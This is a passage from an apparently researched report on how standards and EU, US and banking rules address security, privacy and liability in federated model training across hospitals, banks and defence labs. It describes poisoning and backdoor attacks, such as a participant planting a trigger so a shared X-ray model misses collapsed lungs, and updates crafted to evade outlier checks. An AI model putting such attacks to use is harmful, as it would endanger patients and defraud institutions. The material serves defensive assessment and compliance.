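NIST's main contribution is a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. NIST intends this classification to inform other standards.

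Suppose a hospital employee alters an update so that the shared model misses a collapsed lung whenever a scan has a small mark. In NIST's terms, this is a training-time integrity attack by someone with "model control". It is also a gray-box attack, because the employee knows the model's parameters but not the other hospitals' data. Every participant in an ordinary federation knows at least this much, because the server sends it the model. A consortium that tested only black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than query the model, would be testing only against outsiders.

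The Liverpool prize winners complained that researchers lacked a formal way to express different assumptions about threats. These labels partly provide one, since two consortia that use them can at least check whether they planned for the same attacker.

NIST (2025) treats federated learning as the main setting for model poisoning. Like Khan and colleagues, it warns that attackers can tailor their updates to a defence, and it counts caps and noise as only a partial remedy. Two of its more reassuring remarks apply poorly to small federations:

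- Attacks that lower overall accuracy usually need a large percentage of participants. One hospital in three is already a large percentage.
- Most backdoors fade if the compromised participants don't take part regularly. In a cross-silo federation, they normally take part in every round.

The taxonomy also includes property inference, a threat to commercial secrets in which an attacker learns something about a dataset as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. A bank could use it to estimate how many of a rival's customers had missed loan payments, without identifying any of them. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on federated learning. Differential privacy is a poor defence because it hides individual records, and NIST cites several papers in which it failed to hide the properties of a group.

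NIST's examples of real poisoning resemble the threat to banks, although they do not involve federated learning. Some attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted altered copies of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify the whole ransomware family. Both systems kept learning from what outsiders submitted, as a bank's fraud model learns from customers' payments.

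The report also helps to explain why no standard sets a robustness threshold. Widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has, so people adopt most defences because they seem to work. If a standards body had set a threshold using the attacks known in 2020, a federation might meet it today and still fail against a newer attack.

### Testing a privacy claim

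Privacy claims are easier to examine because differential privacy quantifies them. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published in final form in March 2025 as NIST SP 800-226, explains how to judge such claims. It arranges the factors to consider in a pyramid and describes common "privacy hazards", which are mistakes made when turning the mathematics into working systems. The advice extends to machine learning and comes with sample programs (NIST, 2025).

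Because these are guidelines, they can't require a federation to keep ε below any particular value. Large values are common in practice. According to NIST's taxonomy, the 2020 American census used ε = 19.61. Ignoring δ, the figures published at that value could multiply an attacker's odds of being right about a record by up to about 330 million. An attacker who started with a one-in-a-million suspicion could in principle become 99.7% sure.

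A software bug may also make the stated ε wrong, so the taxonomy recommends privacy audits. Many of these audits use canaries, which are invented records that are easy to recognise. Suppose a hospital federation claims ε = 1. In a separate test run, an auditor prepares 1,000 canaries and tosses a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data. After training, the auditor uses the model to guess which canaries went in.

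If the claim is true, the auditor should get no more than about 73% right on average. A score of 90% would mean that ε is at least the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or 2.2, ignoring δ and chance variation, so the claim would be false. A score of 60% would mean only that ε is at least 0.4, which would not confirm the claim because a better attack might score higher.

NIST also cites a method that audits participant-level privacy in federated learning by adding invented participants instead of invented records. The method suits training across many phones better than training across a few hospitals, because ten invented participants would outnumber three real hospitals.

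### What ETSI requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, has the strictest wording of any document here, with dozens of rules that use "shall". ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard, though this doesn't oblige companies or hospitals to follow it. ETSI did not design it for academics whose systems will never be used outside research, so some medical federations would fall outside its intended use.

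The ETSI standard doesn't mention federated learning, and its roles don't match those in a federation. A hospital that contributes records is a "data custodian". It is also a "developer" if it helps create the model, and a "system operator" once it uses the model on patients. The standard allows one organisation to hold several roles, so each hospital could take on three sets of duties. The table shows how some requirements might apply.

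| ETSI's requirement | How a hospital federation could meet it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Check and clean data, according to each party's access to it | Each hospital checks its own records | Who compares units and labels across hospitals |
| Control attacks through any interface offered to collaborators | The server caps each update it receives | How tight the cap should be |
| Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | The server uses a robust aggregation rule | How many bad hospitals it must tolerate |
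| Evaluate released models again before using them | The hospitals test any model they download as a starting point | Backdoors that the tests don't trigger |
| Keep an audit trail for models and datasets | The server and hospitals sign their logs | Whether the entries are true |
| Publish hashes of model components shared with others | The server publishes the hash of each model it sends out | Whether the model is any good |

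The biggest gap is in the first row. The duty to check data depends on having access to it, which the server's operator in a federation does not have, so a hired operator could meet the requirement without examining any records. ETSI also requires developers to involve data custodians in deciding what data a system needs, but only if the custodians belong to the developer's own organisation. If an outside company develops the model, the consortium's contract would have to give the hospitals' data staff the right to be involved.

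ETSI's definitions also fit central training better than federated training. ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into a training set, which leaves out a participant that alters its update directly. It defines model inversion as an attack that analyses a model's outputs, which leaves out gradient inversion. ETSI offers these only as examples of what a threat model should include, so a federation can add the two missing attacks, but an auditor who checked only ETSI's examples would miss them.

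Data custodians must make sure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data, a requirement that could be especially useful in defence. Before training a model, the three American weapons laboratories would have to agree who may query it. ETSI has also published a technical report on attacks and remedies, *Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (2024), which belongs with the guides.

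### ISO and IEC

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), which has a publication date of 14 October 2026. Although it is formally an International Standard, its stated aim is to inform organisations about threats to AI systems and ways to detect and reduce them, so it offers advice and sets no fixed requirements.

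Based on the draft, ISO27001security, an independent website that follows these standards, expected about a page on each threat, covering its nature, its consequences, and how to detect and reduce it. A page can alert a consortium to poisoning but is too short to help it choose between defences such as Krum and FLTrust. A companion standard on privacy, 27091, was also in draft, and the site thought it likely to appear during 2026.

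### Which claims can somebody test?

A participant might want assurance about five claims, and compliance with a standard for one is no evidence about the others. GovTech Singapore's guide *Privacy and Security Controls* notes, for example, that secure aggregation keeps updates secret but doesn't prevent poisoning.

| Claim | Documents that address it | Does a test exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The training data is sound | ETSI EN 304 223 requires checks; IEEE 2986 covers non-malicious failures | No common test; each federation writes its own |
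| A bad participant can do little harm | IEEE 2986 has a framework for assessing defences; NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks; ETSI EN 304 223 requires resistance | Methods of measurement, but no pass mark |
| Updates and records stay secret | Near and colleagues cover differential privacy; NIST AI 100-2 covers audits; IEEE 2986 covers privacy requirements | In part: an audit can disprove a stated ε but not confirm it |
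| The server combined the updates correctly | ITU F.748.35 covers parameter exchange; IEEE 3127 covers auditing through a ledger | No standard test, although zero-knowledge proofs could provide one |
| Somebody can trace each contribution | IEEE 3127 covers traceability; ETSI EN 304 223 requires audit trails and hashes | In part: anyone can recompute a hash, but not confirm that a log entry is true |

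The standards cover correct aggregation least, although it is the easiest of the five to test. A checker can verify a zero-knowledge proof with a yes-or-no test, without guessing what an attacker might try. Yet the public descriptions of the ITU and IEEE documents include no requirement for one. A standard format for such proofs would let a bank check a hired server without relying on that server's software.

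None of the bodies behind these documents appears to certify federated training runs, though a national or commercial scheme may exist. The IEEE white paper describes itself as a possible basis for certification but names no scheme. NIST launched a testbed for privacy-enhancing technologies but announced it as a project, not a conformity test (NIST, 2025).

ETSI's TS 104 216, a method for assessing AI systems against EN 304 223, is the closest thing to a conformity test. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It would have the same gaps as the standard, so a federation could pass without anyone having compared its members' data.

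Organisations can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. *ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), on the website AI Era, reports that the standard has 38 AI-specific controls but no technical security controls, and that a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue certificates. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is sound, so the hospital with the wrong glucose units could hold one.

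A consortium can fill some of these gaps in its own contract. The ten hospitals could agree to use the framework in IEEE 2986, add the six attacks from their assurance case, and reject any model that one bad hospital could push above a 10% miss rate. ETSI recommends independent security testers with relevant skills, and the hospitals could hire one to repeat the simulations. This would give members a pass-or-fail result, but an outsider would still have to judge whether the six attacks were hard enough.

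## What do regulators demand of the training process?

A consortium can usually choose its technical standards, but not the laws that apply to it. Europe's main law on AI, the AI Act, places most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The provider is responsible for the quality of the training data, even though it may be unable to see that data in a federation.

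The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Many of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the supporting standards were late and the EU postponed the duties. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), sets one date for uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas and a later one for AI in products that already need safety approval. National Law Review gives credit assessment as an example of the first group and medical devices of the second.

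| Jointly trained model | Position under the AI Act | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scores people's creditworthiness | High-risk by use | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnoses from X-rays, as a device that needs outside approval | High-risk as a product | 2 August 2028 |
| Detects payment fraud | Excepted from the credit category | No date, unless another category applies |
| Serves only scientific research | Outside the Act | None |
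| Serves only military or national security purposes | Outside the Act | None |

Because of the fraud exception, the high-risk duties probably would not apply to models like those Swift and J.P. Morgan tested. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American cancer network that sold its model to European hospitals would therefore have to comply.

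A system already on the market when the new duties start to apply to it does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. A company that released an X-ray model in July 2028 could therefore keep supplying it in 2029 without meeting them. The amending law does not settle whether retraining the same network with an eleventh hospital's data would count as a change of design.

### Answering for data the provider cannot see

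The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the amended rules on training data. A provider's data management must cover where the data came from, why it was first collected, how it was labelled and cleaned, and what biases and gaps it contains. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary omits that qualification, which makes the duty sound stricter than it is. *Recital 67* of the Act's introductory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, counts labels as part of the data. The wrong tumour outlines at Site 48 would therefore have been a data governance problem as well as a scientific one.

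Article 10 allows the combined data to meet these quality criteria, so a children's hospital doesn't need adult patients if other members of the federation have them. But this could also hide a local failure. If ten hospitals have equal numbers of scans, and one mislabels 40% of its scans while the others make no mistakes, only 4% of the combined labels are wrong. The Act doesn't set an acceptable error rate for labels.

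The European Commission's *Recital 69* page endorses technology that, like federated learning, allows "algorithms to be brought to the data" without copying raw records, but adds that the Act's data governance duties still apply. A provider therefore can't defend a badly trained model on the grounds that privacy law kept it from looking at the records.

It can ask the participants to look instead. In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, and Spain's data protection agency describe three ways to judge data from a distance:

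- The server can request statistics about each dataset and give more weight to participants whose data resembles the rest. This would count against the children's hospital.
- It can test whether adding a participant's model improves the shared one. The answer depends on whose patients are in the test set.
- It can measure how far training moves a participant's parameters. The paper cites conflicting views on whether a large movement is a good sign, depending on how similar the participants' data is.

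None of these alone would satisfy Article 10, because none shows whether a label is right. The provider still needs local checks and a contract that requires each hospital to do them and report the results.

The Act requires a written agreement between a provider and any third party that supplies an AI model, tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the agreement must cover the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The list of what third parties supply doesn't include data. A hospital that sends its locally trained model arguably supplies an AI model, and one that computes updates arguably supplies a service, but the text doesn't mention either case. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes more broadly that real supply chains are often more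 complex than the roles in the Act. The duty exempts most suppliers of free, open-source tools, so a provider may have no agreement with whoever maintains its training software.

Checking for bias is also difficult because it can require sensitive data such as patients' ethnic origin. The amended Act allows this when other data wouldn't work, but only if no other party receives or accesses the sensitive data. Suppose a company wants to know whether its X-ray model misses collapsed lungs more often in Black patients. Hospitals could not use this permission to send the company their patients' records, but each could calculate its own miss rates by ethnic group and send only those. The permission covers providers and deployers (organisations that use a system). A hospital that contributes data but never uses the model is neither, and would need another legal basis.

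### Records and poisoning

The record-keeping duty applies more to a system's operation than to its training. High-risk systems must automatically record events over their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after release, and monitoring its operation. A hospital would log how the finished model behaves on its patients, but the article does not require a signed entry for every training round. The technical documentation partly covers training, since a provider must describe its training methods and the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of its data. A fact sheet built during training could supply much of this information.

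Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers poisoning. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, data poisoning means manipulating the training data, and model poisoning means manipulating pre-trained components used in training, whereas in federated learning research model poisoning usually means corrupting an update. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a malicious participant in federated learning may be fully authorised.

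| Event | Closest wording in Article 15 | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes labels at a hospital | Data poisoning | None |
| The downloaded starting model contains a backdoor | Model poisoning | None |
| A hospital uses the wrong glucose units | Errors, faults or inconsistencies | How resilient the system must be |
| A participant sends a deliberately corrupted update | Possibly "model flaws" | An update is neither training data nor a pre-trained component, and the sender may be authorised |

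The article probably covers the last case at least partly. It lists attacks that protection must address, where appropriate, but doesn't limit protection to those attacks. A provider must also achieve an appropriate level of robustness in general. A regulator could reasonably expect some defence against a bad participant, but a lawyer for the provider could dispute that.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds shortcomings in Article 15 and sets out to connect its legal terms with machine-learning research. It interprets robustness and cybersecurity as both requiring resilience to disruptions in performance. That reading would help here, because a missed diagnosis harms a patient in the same way whether an attack or an error caused it. Article 15 leaves the measurement of robustness to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage.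 Neither the article nor the technical standards set a pass mark.

Regulators' technical advice can also be too optimistic. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper states that detecting statistical outliers among updates can usually mitigate data poisoning. Subtler attacks on the updates themselves, such as A Little Is Enough, can evade these checks.

### Are updates and models personal data?

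Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to the records at each hospital whether or not they leave the building. The hospital needs a legal basis for training on them, and it must inform patients and keep the records secure. The GDPR may also cover what the hospital sends out, depending on what somebody could learn from it.

A technical report from the European Data Protection Supervisor says that, before training starts, the controller must determine whether anyone can extract information about an individual from what the participants exchange. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it must make this assessment for each system. The report says that reconstructing this information is likely to be difficult and often impossible, but warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. It also states that it isn't the Supervisor's policy position.

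A general answer would fail because updates differ in how much they reveal. In the readmission model described earlier, an update from one training step on one patient revealed that patient's exact data, but an update that blends many records might not reveal any.

Even exact values are personal data only if they relate to somebody identifiable. In September 2025, in a case between the Supervisor and the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying the person. The same update might therefore be personal data for the hospital, which can look up the patient, but not for a server operator with no such access. This argument is weaker if the operator is another hospital in the same town, which might be able to identify the patient.

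The finished model needs a separate assessment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anybody could extract the training data directly or obtain it through queries. Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that large language models do not store personal data, because their parameters hold only statistical relationships. On that view, the three hospitals in a small federation could share a language model without treating the transfer as a disclosure of patient data, whereas under the Board's opinion they would first need evidence from extraction attacks.

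A federation therefore has more to assess than a central developer does, since it must examine the exchanged models as well as the final one, but it avoids a central store of records that one breach could expose. According to the Supervisor's paper, keeping records local can also make it easier to justify large-scale use of health data in the impact assessment the GDPR requires.

When a patient withdraws consent, the shared model may already have learned from their record, so deleting the local copy may not be enough if the model counts as personal data. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning*, a law firm's note on drug development, says that only the local site is affected, which is true of the stored record but not necessarily of the model. In the basic scheme, each hospital's separate update also crosses the border before the server aggregates it, although the note says that only aggregated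 updates do. Secure aggregation would fix this, or a server in each country could combine local updates before sending them on.

A consortium can consult regulators before it starts. Every EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised test programme, operating by 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The data protection authority should take part when a sandbox project uses personal data, so the hospitals could get the authority's opinion on their model updates before connecting real records.

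### Medical models that change after approval

Medical device regulators approve a particular product, but a federation can produce a different one every time it retrains. The US FDA can approve a plan for later changes together with the device. The developer describes each planned change, how it will be made and tested, and its risks. Once the plan is approved, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

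For an X-ray model, the plan might allow yearly retraining with up to five more hospitals. The developer would release the new version only if it missed no more than 10% of collapsed lungs at any site. The plan would not cover a new use, such as deciding which patients the radiologist sees first.

In the EU, an outside assessor called a notified body approves most diagnostic software, and it must also approve later changes that could affect safety or performance. Under the AI Act, a planned change that the provider documented at the first assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, but it may still need approval under the device rules.

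The overlap between the two laws may shrink. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission can limit some AI Act duties, including those on data and robustness, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It must adopt the details by 2 August 2027, so a consortium planning for 2028 can't yet know exactly which data duties will apply to its device.

In joint principles published in 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts said developers should use data that represents the intended patients and keep test data independent of training data. Independence is harder to confirm in a federation. If a patient had scans at two hospitals, one might use her scans for training and the other for testing, which would inflate the test result. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding records that two datasets share, could identify such patients without exposing the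 others. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper suggests this method for judging data quality, but the method seems better suited to finding duplicate patients.

EU medical device law exempts some devices that a health institution makes for its own use, but not those it transfers to another legal entity. Legally separate hospitals that build and share one model would therefore have difficulty relying on that exemption.

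### Banking rules

Because fraud detection falls outside the AI Act's credit category, general banking rules matter more for most federated projects. American supervisors set the pattern for model risk in 2011 with their guidance SR 11-7. It asked banks to assess the data behind a model, have independent staff challenge and validate it, and monitor its results. These responsibilities also covered models bought from vendors. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles since 2024. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank should check the current text in each country where it operates.

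Under these principles, a bank in a federation can't accept the shared model just because 12 other banks helped to train it. It can examine its own records and test the model on its own confirmed frauds. For the other banks' data, it needs evidence from them, such as summaries of how they label fraud and how long they wait for victims' reports. The guidance sets no limit on how much harm one bad member may do.

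The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and control their suppliers. A bank that hires a company to run the federation's server remains responsible for its own compliance. The contract must cover, among other things, where the supplier processes data, how the bank can recover that data and how either side can end the arrangement. For critical services, it must also give the bank the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

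These rules fit an intruder on the server better than they fit criminals who send harmless payments to mislead a fraud model. Such criminals do not break into any system, so the bank might have no reportable incident under DORA even though its model had stopped detecting a type of fraud. Independent validation under model-risk rules is more likely to expose the problem, if the validators test each fraud type separately.

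### What defence guidance makes public

If a developer sells its drone model to a civilian rescue service as well as to an army, the AI Act's military exemption does not cover the civilian use.

The most relevant public advice is *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It covers risks from the data supply chain, malicious changes to data, and drift, in which real data gradually becomes less like the training data. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking hashes, digitally signing approved versions and restricting access. It mentions federated learning as a way to limit data sharing.

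These measures suit the weapons laboratories' documents better than a drone's photographs, because a laboratory can review a document before signing it. The signature on a drone's photograph of a tank would prove only which camera took it, not whether the tank was a decoy. The guidance is also advisory and creates no general legal duty.

Armed forces have binding security rules for classified systems, but outsiders can't read many of them. Public documents do not show what tests America's weapons laboratories had to pass before training on classified machines, or whether those tests included poisoned updates. Because each state applies its own secrecy rules, allies training a joint model would also need to agree on who may inspect the training records when something goes wrong.

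### One hospital's bad labels, another hospital's patient

Suppose a company sells an X-ray model that it trained with ten European hospitals, one of which carelessly mislabelled many of its scans. The model then misses a collapsed lung at another of the hospitals, and the patient suffers lasting harm. Several bodies of law apply, and the defendant differs between them.

| Law | Who is most exposed | Position of the tenth hospital |
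|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The company, as provider | No defined role as a contributor of data |
| Medical-device rules | The company, as manufacturer | A supplier that the company should control |
| Product liability | The company, without proof of carelessness | Liable if its contribution counts as a defective component |
| Negligence | The third hospital, if its doctors relied on the model carelessly | Possibly liable, if the patient can prove carelessness and cause |
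| Data protection | Whoever controlled the unlawful use of personal data | Answerable for its own use of patient records |

The AI Act lets regulators penalise the company but does not itself compensate the patient. Her simplest claim is probably under product liability law. A new EU directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. She would have to show that the model was defective and caused her injury, though courts can ease that burden in technically complex cases. Data protection law is a poor fit for her claim because the training error concerned other people's scans, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper distinguishes the quality of training data from the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

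Lawyers could argue over whether the tenth hospital supplied a component. The directive defines a component to include intangible items built into a product, which might cover a model update. But it excludes mere information from its definition of "product", and the hospital could say that a label is only information. The answer may depend on whether the hospital sent labels or a trained model, even though the same mistake caused the injury in either case.

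The consortium's contract determines who ultimately bears the cost. Suppose a court awards the patient €300,000 against the company, and the contract requires a hospital to repay losses caused by its bad labels, up to €100,000. The company recovers €100,000 from the hospital and bears the other €200,000. The contract can't reduce what the patient receives. It can also require local checks and on-site audits, which make errors more likely to be found, and insurance, which makes it more likely that somebody can pay for them.

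To recover the €100,000, the company has to prove that the tenth hospital's labels caused the miss. An auditor could use the hospital's signed hash to confirm which records it trained on, then have specialists relabel a sample. The company could also retrain the model several times with that hospital and several times without it. If only the versions trained without it find the collapsed lung, and all of them do, the bad labels are the likely cause. The tenth hospital would reply that the company, as provider, had its own duty to check the data and should share the blame.

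It is less clear who the provider is when hospitals build the model together without a company. Each hospital might count as a provider, or none might accept the role. Forming a separate legal entity to hold the approval and the insurance would give patients and regulators someone to contact. Even then, a hospital that retrains the shared model on its own patients' data becomes the provider of the new version under the AI Act if the retraining amounts to a substantial modification. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

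A leak of patient data would lead to a different dispute, over who controlled the processing. The hospitals might call the server's operator a processor, which only follows instructions. But the Court of Justice held in 2018, in a case about a Facebook page, that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the personal data. An operator that chose the model's purpose and the training program could therefore share responsibility for records it never saw. If it does, a patient harmed by a GDPR breach can claim full compensation from any controller responsible for the harm, and the controllers must then divide the cost among themselves.

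This uncertainty affects who joins. *Data Regulation 2026 Platform Economy Monitor* (2026) reports that data holders in heavily regulated sectors often face legal risks out of proportion to the benefits they expect from sharing. A low limit on liability may persuade a cautious hospital to join, but it also gives the hospital less reason to pay a second person to check its labels.
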